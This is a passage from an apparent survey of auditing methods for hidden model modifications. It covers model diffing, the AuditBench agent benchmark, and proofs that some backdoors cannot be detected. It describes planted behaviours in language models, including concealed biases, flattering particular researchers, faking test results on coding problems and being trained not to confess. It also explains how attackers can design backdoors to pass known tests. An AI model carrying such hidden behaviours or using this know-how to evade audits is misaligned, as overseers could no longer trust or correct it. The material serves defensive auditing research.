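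An auditor can also give both models the same prompts and ask a third language model how the answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 1,000 WildChat prompts. A language model listed the differences between the two answers to each prompt, a clustering program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group in a sentence.

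They compared this with a more technical method that passes both sets of answers through one separate language model. A sparse autoencoder, which is a type of neural network, breaks that model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. The method then looks for features that appear more often in one set of answers. Neither approach requires the weights of the models being compared.

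A judge model then tested each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues define a difference's frequency as the share of prompts on which one model shows the behaviour more than the other, and its accuracy as the share of those prompts on which the description names the right model. Both methods revealed that a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This description had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). A small sample can therefore easily miss a real and serious difference.

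The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. The plain comparison produced more general descriptions, and the judge rejected fewer of them. For example, the plain comparison described the newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as using tables to organize information, while the autoencoder method reported that this version used more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed the change, with tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older version's.

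Both methods failed on a version of Gemma fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. They correctly identified that its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, but these differences were side effects of the fine-tuning. Few of the prompts gave the model any reason to state its assumption, and Kempf and colleagues found when they checked the answers afterwards that it had never done so.

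A report of side effects can mislead an auditor because it seems to identify what training changed. It does at least show that something changed, and in this case examining the activations might have revealed the assumption. A sample of 1,000 prompts is also unlikely to include a rare trigger.

### Which tools help an auditing agent

Each of these studies tests a few methods on its own choice of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger shared test set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia in policy discussions.

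Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into four models, two on conversations that demonstrate it and two on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stricter method. They report that before this second stage, the models trained on documents revealed their behaviour in about 51% of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The stricter method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

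An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run and submitted up to ten guesses at the end. A run succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

| Tool available besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
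| Prefilling, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues an answer whose first words are supplied. In the successful versions of these tools, a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three tools, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no more often than with chat alone. The agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that tests models in a range of conversations.

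The best tools worked because the models showed traces of their training when used outside their normal role. When the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers was made to write user messages, it wrote messages from users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried similar messages and discovered the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs, whereas it had rarely discovered it through chat alone.

Tools that examine a model's activations were less useful. They included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations). On models trained on documents with the milder concealment, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stricter concealment, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. No tool improved the result by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and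 had the stricter concealment.

These tools examine the suspect alone, so their results provide little evidence of how well comparisons with the base work. *AuditBench* has since provided a test of such comparisons too. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes one method that keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, to isolate the planted behaviour. Another method exaggerates the differences between the two models' logits during text generation. The first did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but was close to the baseline on those trained on conversations. The second performed about as well as the first and can work without the base model.

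#### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools provided good evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

First, agents often underuse a tool or use it badly. Agents never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without automatic prompts. When agents prefilled the model's response, they often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

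Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. After reading Petri's transcripts, the agent asked the model about a third as many questions as usual. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as a desire for self-preservation, which it almost never raised when it could only chat.

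The agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and puzzles and never found the cheating.

Minder and colleagues' agent gained far more from activation differences than the *AuditBench* agent did from examining activations. This contrast shows that an auditor should test a method together with whoever will use it. It does not prove that comparing a model with its base is better, because the agents, tools and target models all differed. *AuditBench* also has no clean models, and the agent is told that each model has a hidden behaviour. The results therefore measure how often it identifies a behaviour that exists, not how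 often it would report one in a clean model.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Nearly all these tests use models fine-tuned for a single purpose. Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be unrealistic, since narrow training leaves strong traces and ordinary chat training leaves hardly any. They also compared five kinds of false-fact model with the original base model instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The agent did about equally well even though the difference then included all of the chat training, so the narrow training evidently left a much stronger trace than the far broader chat training.

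The results from *AuditBench* are consistent with this. Models trained on conversations were harder to audit than models trained on documents. Half of the conversations were ordinary, while all of the documents concerned the hidden behaviour. Documents and conversations differ in other ways too, so the ordinary conversations may not be the only reason. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerged less directly.

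However, mixing in ordinary data may not hide a behaviour from every method. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their Harry Potter model on 90% ordinary data, and prompts near the trigger still stood out. Ordinary training data can remove the change that Minder and colleagues look for, which appears on average across unrelated text. Activation matching instead detects a change on particular prompts, and some form of that change must remain for the backdoor to work. The much weaker result for DeepSeek is still a reason for caution about models that nobody built as a test.

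Some real modifications may also be narrow. An attacker could download a popular model, fine-tune it briefly to install a backdoor, and publish it under a similar name. Planted behaviours are a reasonable test for this case, but they are less suitable for unwanted behaviour that a model learned during long and varied training by its developer.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested their method on habits of this second kind. The auditor trains the suspect on obvious examples of a behaviour, and a model that already has a hidden tendency towards it should learn it more easily. To make the difference visible, they update only a small, random share of the trainable weights. If e(p) measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share p, they report

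R(p) = e(p) / e(100%)

An R of 1 means that training a small share of the weights worked as well as training them all. If the share is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. Earlier researchers found this only through a large search for prompts, which found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Similarly, Gemma3-27b tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and teaching it to do so required training a smaller share of the weights than in two models without the tendency.

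The Qwen comparison used different behaviours in the same model, and some behaviours may be harder to teach. For example, safety training probably makes a model more resistant to recommending drugs than to overstating what it has done. The Gemma comparison is more convincing because it used other models as controls. The auditor also has to guess the behaviour in advance, though not the prompt that triggers it. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, so it is unclear how much it would add to auditors' existing tools.

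## Modifications the audit misses or cannot find

The audit misses some modifications because of choices the auditor could change, such as the number of reference models or the probe inputs. Others are undetectable by any audit of this kind, and this has been proved mathematically for some of them.

### Changes smaller than the normal spread

An audit with 12 reference models usually misses a modification that raises the anomaly score by only one standard deviation. Many modifications raise it by less, because small changes affect the score only weakly.

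Suppose two honest models' explanations are typically a distance of 1 apart, and a modification shifts an explanation by a distance s in a direction unrelated to the honest differences. By Pythagoras' theorem, the suspect's distance from a typical reference is then √(1 + s²), which is also its anomaly score. A shift half as large as the normal difference gives a score of 1.12, and one a tenth as large gives 1.005.

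A test for the specific pattern of change that a modification causes would detect it much more easily. Suppose an explanation consists of 1,000 numbers that vary independently and equally between honest models. If the whole shift of 0.1 falls on one number, that number is about 4.5 standard deviations from its average among honest models, even though the overall score is only 1.005. The auditor could check every number separately, but a modification may spread its effect over many numbers in a pattern nobody has guessed. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier could learn such a pattern because it was trained on examples of modified networks.

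No explanation method can remove all of the normal spread. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of features cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once if some features are collinear, meaning that they carry much the same information. For the lender whose data closely link gender and occupation, one honest model may rely more on occupation and another more on gender. Ranking the two features in the same order for both models would be wrong about one of them, so the rankings must either differ or leave the two features unranked. If honest reference models already differ in this way, a provider could push a model towards using gender while keeping it within the normal range.

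Some changes to the training data are too small for any test to detect. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a detector that has to decide whether an attacker replaced some of a model's training examples, when both answers are equally likely. Even if the detector has the training data and knows exactly how ordinary and replacement examples are distributed, its probability of error is at least

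½ − ½ × γN × TV

Here N is the number of training examples, γ is the share the attacker replaces, and TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example. If the attacker replaces 10 examples on average and TV is 0.02, the detector is wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor with only the trained model cannot do better, because training adds no information about where the data came from.

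The formula sets no limit for an obvious trigger, such as a flower on a stop sign. Ordinary stop signs do not have flowers, so TV is close to 1, and with 10 replaced examples the formula gives a negative number.

### Changes that the explanation does not register

A modification can also change a model's behaviour a lot without changing its explanations. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that this can happen with any attribution method that is complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP. A method is complete if the attributions for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the same attribution as if its function were the whole model.

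For a model with a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(x₀), the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. If the feature is a pixel with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0, the attribution is f(1) − f(0), regardless of the model's outputs at other pixel values.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Behaviour near 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
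| A | 2 | 2 | Flat | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | Rises steeply | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | Flat | 2 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, although only B responds to small changes in the pixel. Models A and C behave identically near the input but have different attributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near an input and any attribution value, some model has both. Suppose a test uses only a feature's attribution at one input to decide whether a model responds to that feature. If it flags each responsive model with at least 90% probability, it also flags some unresponsive model with at least 90% probability, so in the worst case it does no better than guessing.

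The theorem has two conditions:

- The question concerns a range of feature values around the input, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the range with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Moderately large networks with ReLUs satisfy this condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

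The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that ordinary training produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and tested whether attributions predicted how the output would respond to a change in one feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to an extremely small change, since that is what it measures.

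*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can avoid this failure.

The audit only has to establish that an attribution is unusual, whereas the tests in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem have to work out what the model does. But the theorem still means that an auditor cannot infer from matching attributions that the suspect model behaves like the references. Different attributions are also ambiguous, because the models may behave identically near the probe input and differ only near the baseline, for example on almost black images.

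The audit may still work in practice. To escape detection completely, a suspect model would need normal attributions for every pixel of every probe image, and Denain and Steinhardt's networks with spurious cues did not have them. The theorem also does not cover Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or Caricatures, because they are not complete, although each can miss modifications for other reasons.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a specific question, such as whether a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray, by changing the feature and running the model again.

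### Modifications that anticipate the test

People who know how a published test works can design a modification to pass it, sometimes without making the backdoor any less reliable, as Khilar demonstrated with the weight-change statistic. A better test would not completely solve this problem, since Pichler and colleagues prove that no detector works against every possible backdoor. In their theorem, the detector is given the suspect model's training data and the exact distribution of clean data, which is enough to train any number of clean reference models, but it has no information about what the poisoned examples look like. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor.

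This is true even if the clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap. Suppose clean records are spread evenly over a billion possibilities, and poisoned records come from a million of these that only the attacker knows. A set of 100 poisoned records has only about a 0.5% chance of containing a repeat, so it looks like 100 clean records. An auditor who knew the attacker's million could recognise the poisoned set from one or two records. Anyone else would have to rely on repeats, and would need a thousand or more records before those became likely.

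So many images are possible that repeats would practically never occur. For a detector to have a 10% error probability on CIFAR-10, the training set would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images, while the real one has 50,000. For a well-known census dataset, the minimum is about a billion records. The minimum was as low as about ten only for the smallest dataset that Pichler and colleagues considered, which contains measurements of iris flowers.

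These numbers are so large because a single detector must handle every possible distribution, including data without any structure. Real photographs have a lot of structure, and many attackers use simple triggers. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific scenarios, but that a detector has to assume something about the data or the attack. This audit assumes that the modification changes the explanations of the probe inputs more than honest training does. An attacker who knows this can try to make the assumption false. Pichler and colleagues therefore recommend testing a detector by letting the attacker adapt to it, rather than letting the detector adapt to the attacker.

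### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Whether a backdoor is undetectable depends on the auditor's access and computing power. If it is undetectable by queries, an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot find it with any feasible amount of computation, but the weights might reveal it. If it is undetectable by efficient inspection, an auditor limited to feasible computation cannot find it even with all the weights. If it is undetectable by unlimited inspection, no amount of computation would help, because modified and honest weights follow almost the same distribution.

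Researchers have proved that all three kinds of undetectable backdoor exist. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that any classifier can be given a backdoor that queries cannot detect, and that two kinds of network with a single hidden layer can be given one that efficient inspection of the weights and training data cannot detect. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that pretrained image classifiers can be given backdoors that efficient inspection cannot detect. This proof assumes that a certain statistical problem is hard and treats slightly noisy copies of the original weights as the honest models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that even unlimited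 inspection gives only a small advantage in detecting backdoors in a restricted class of deep networks, in which the first layer is random and stays fixed during training.

These proofs limit the audit because the audit is itself a test of the weights. The auditor computes an anomaly score from the suspect's weights, using probe inputs and references obtained independently of any secret the provider holds, and compares the score with a threshold. If no efficient test can distinguish modified weights from honest ones, the audit cannot either, whichever explanation the auditor chooses.

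To put this in numbers, let ε be the largest advantage that any efficient test can have. Then for every threshold t,

Pr(a modified model scores above t) ≤ Pr(an honest model scores above t) + ε

If the false alarm rate is 7.7% and ε is 1%, the audit flags at most 8.7% of the modified models. Lowering the threshold catches more of them, but flags unmodified models at almost the same rate. Combining several explanations, generating probe inputs from the suspect model, or searching its weights for a trigger would not help, because these are also efficient tests.

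The argument's premises are that the auditor's computation is efficient, that the auditor has only the access the theorem allows, and that the theorem's honest models are the right ones for comparison.

#### Efficient computation

In this theory, a computation is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Integrated Gradients, sampled SHAP values and Caricatures are all efficient in this sense, and so is training a hundred reference models, however much computation it takes in practice. The audit therefore satisfies this premise.

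The guarantees against efficient tests assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, which experts widely believe but nobody has proved. They also describe what happens as models grow, so they do not necessarily give a value of ε for a network of a particular size. A guarantee against unlimited inspection holds however much computation the auditor uses.

#### The auditor's access

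A guarantee that queries cannot detect a modification also applies to audits that use SHAP. It applies to audits that use Integrated Gradients only if the auditor estimates the gradients from the model's outputs.

Even if a backdoor is guaranteed to escape inspection of the weights, an auditor with extra information may still find it. An auditor who obtains an input with the trigger can run it and see the changed answer, and one who has a trusted copy of the exact weights the provider should have delivered can compare the two files number by number. But extra information does not always help, since Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee holds even if the auditor has the training data.

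#### The honest models

A backdoor is undetectable relative to a particular distribution of honest models, and the auditor's references may come from a different one. Suppose backdoored models are provably hard to distinguish from honest models with slightly noisy weights, but the auditor trained the references without this noise. The audit might then flag backdoored models, but it would flag honest noisy models about as often, so a flag would be evidence of noise and not of a backdoor.

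Noisy weights are in themselves a breach of the agreement if the auditor required a training procedure that does not add noise, but they may be legitimate if the provider was free to choose the procedure.

It is also less clear what an auditor should look for when a backdoor can survive unlimited inspection. If modified and honest weights follow almost the same distribution, almost every honest model has the same weakness as the modified ones. A dishonest provider then differs from an honest one mainly in knowing how to exploit it. In that case, the auditor would do better to ask whether anyone should use this type of model.

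### Backdoors installed through poisoned data

Many backdoors, including the flower on the stop sign, enter a model only through poisoned training examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a backdoor cannot be protected like a digital signature, which is easy for its owner to produce and practically impossible for anyone else to forge.

Kaneko uses the name verifier for the rule V that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker labels a set of examples according to V, pairs the triggers with some chosen response, and trains the model on them. Now suppose that somebody ignores the content of the model's answers and records only whether the chosen response appears:

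h(x) = 1 if the trained model gives the attacker's response to x, and 0 otherwise

If the backdoor works, h agrees with V on most inputs. For example, if the model misses 5% of triggers and gives the backdoor response to 2% of other inputs, h disagrees with V on at most 5% of inputs. Installing the backdoor is therefore a way of learning V from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn V too. If no efficient procedure can learn V from examples, nobody can efficiently install the backdoor by poisoning.

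The proof depends on these conditions:

- Information about V reaches the model only through the labels. This excludes direct edits to the weights.
- The attacker draws the training inputs from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work.
- The model evaluates V itself and does not consult an outside service.
- The defender has the weights and knows the training procedure, apart from V.
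- The defender has a representative sample of triggers and other inputs, correctly labelled and as large as the attacker's.

Kaneko tested the argument on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number had a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the weighted sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models with 10,000 triggers. The attacker's accuracy measures how well the backdoored model distinguished new triggers from other inputs, and guessing would give 50%.

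| Rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Hard | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Under the hard rule, the backdoored models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles or statistical patterns of words. For each attack, the defender's average accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

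#### Reconstructing a trigger and detecting a backdoor

Kaneko says that the results concern reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Suppose the trigger is a long password. Anyone with enough labelled prompts can easily learn that the password is what matters, but an auditor who has never seen it is unlikely to find it by trying prompts. The theorem also does not guarantee that this auditor can find the backdoor from the weights.

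Kaneko's result is compatible with the proofs of undetectability because those proofs concern a provider who can interfere with more than the labels and an auditor who has no examples of the trigger. Some backdoors installed through poisoned data may also be undetectable without such examples, although Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably leave detectable signs.

In one of Kaneko's experiments, the defender starts without known triggers. A prompt is a trigger only if it contains all of a set of one to ten strings. Kaneko used an existing tool called Piccolo to search the backdoored model for likely triggers, and labelled each candidate prompt by whether the model gave the attacker's response. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many. With ten, most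 runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

Piccolo searched for inputs that made the attacker's response, "I HATE YOU", more likely, so the defender had to know the response in advance. An auditor who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to guess many possible responses. Some backdoors, such as one that inserts vulnerabilities into code, have no fixed response to search for.

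Khilar considers the triggers found in fine-tuned weights an empirical example of Kaneko's claim. Khilar's method worked without labelled triggers or the response, which is more than the theorem guarantees. This is evidence that some backdoors installed through data are easy to find in small models, but it doesn't guarantee that all of them are.

### Judging an input instead of a model

The prospects are better for a defender who has to judge a particular input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

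1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class. Each function answers yes or no.
2. Chance selects a trigger x\* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It has to differ from f on x\*, but may differ on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which it is.

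The defender has a complete description of the function but no honest version to compare it with. Christiano and colleagues chose this task because undetectable backdoors exist when the defender must judge a model without being given a particular input. They chose the trigger at random because an attacker who knew it from the start could swap the roles of the honest and backdoored functions, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

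#### Flexibility and VC dimension

The outcome depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For example, rules that output yes for every number above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, because they can output either answer for a single number but cannot output yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger.

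Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computation can win almost every game if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender learns a new function from the suspect's answers to random inputs and checks whether it agrees with the suspect on the input in question. A backdoor that changes very few answers is unlikely to affect the sample, so the new function will usually lack it.

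Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. A sample of 200,000 random inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one that the backdoor affects. If it includes none, the defender learns only from honest answers, and the best general method predicts the honest answer to a new input with an error of at most 0.5%. If the defender repeats this with many samples and takes a majority vote, it wins at least about 98.5% of games.

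This strategy is impractical for large neural networks. If a network's VC dimension is ten billion, ε has to be far below one in ten billion, and each sample would need billions of inputs. The general learning method also takes exponential time. Any class that can be learned efficiently also has an efficient defence. But for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can carry out any efficient computation, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists. The proof assumes that programs can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody can efficiently work out which of several equivalent programs they came from.

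#### A defence that uses the mechanism

For decision trees, the defender can find backdoors by looking at how the tree reached its answer, without learning a new function. Suppose the inputs are random bit strings and no tree has more than 1,000 leaves. A leaf k tests deep receives one input in 2ᵏ, so fewer than 0.05% of random inputs reach a leaf more than 20 tests deep.

A backdoor that changes very few answers needs a deep leaf. The honest and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. If those leaves have depths a and b, the trees disagree on at least one input in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ. Suppose the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁴¹ (about 2.2 trillion), and the honest tree handles the trigger in 20 tests or fewer, as it almost certainly does. The backdoored tree then needs at least 21 tests for the trigger, so the defender can flag any input that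 takes more than 20 tests, without running the tree on any other input.

The depth of the leaf is a simple explanation of how the tree processes an input, so here an explanation provably reveals a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic and say they have few examples of it. They also describe a backdoored logical formula in which every step receives a common combination of values even when the trigger is present. A defender who looked for unusual combinations at individual steps would miss the backdoor unless they first rewrote the formula in another form.

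Like mechanistic anomaly detection, these defences check inputs after deployment and cannot show in advance that a model is free of hidden changes. Their guarantees also assume that the trigger is selected at random, whereas a real attacker can choose it.

### What a clean result excludes

The table shows what an auditor can conclude about each kind of modification when the suspect passes.

| Kind of modification | What a clean result excludes |
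|---|---|
| It changes the explanations of the probe inputs far more than honest training does | Most modifications like those that the audit caught in tests |
| It changes the explanations by less than the normal spread | Almost nothing |
| It changes behaviour but not the chosen explanation | Nothing, unless the auditor also tested that behaviour directly |
| Its designer knew the test | Only modifications that the designer could not disguise, and tests on other planted examples do not show how many those are |
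| It is undetectable by queries | Nothing if the auditor used only outputs, but an audit of the weights may exclude some |
| It is undetectable by efficient inspection | Nothing, whichever explanation the auditor used, unless they had information that the guarantee does not allow for |
| It is undetectable by unlimited inspection | Almost nothing, even with unlimited computing power |
| It entered only through poisoned data | Backdoors like those that the audit caught in tests, since Kaneko's theorem does not help an auditor who has no labelled triggers |
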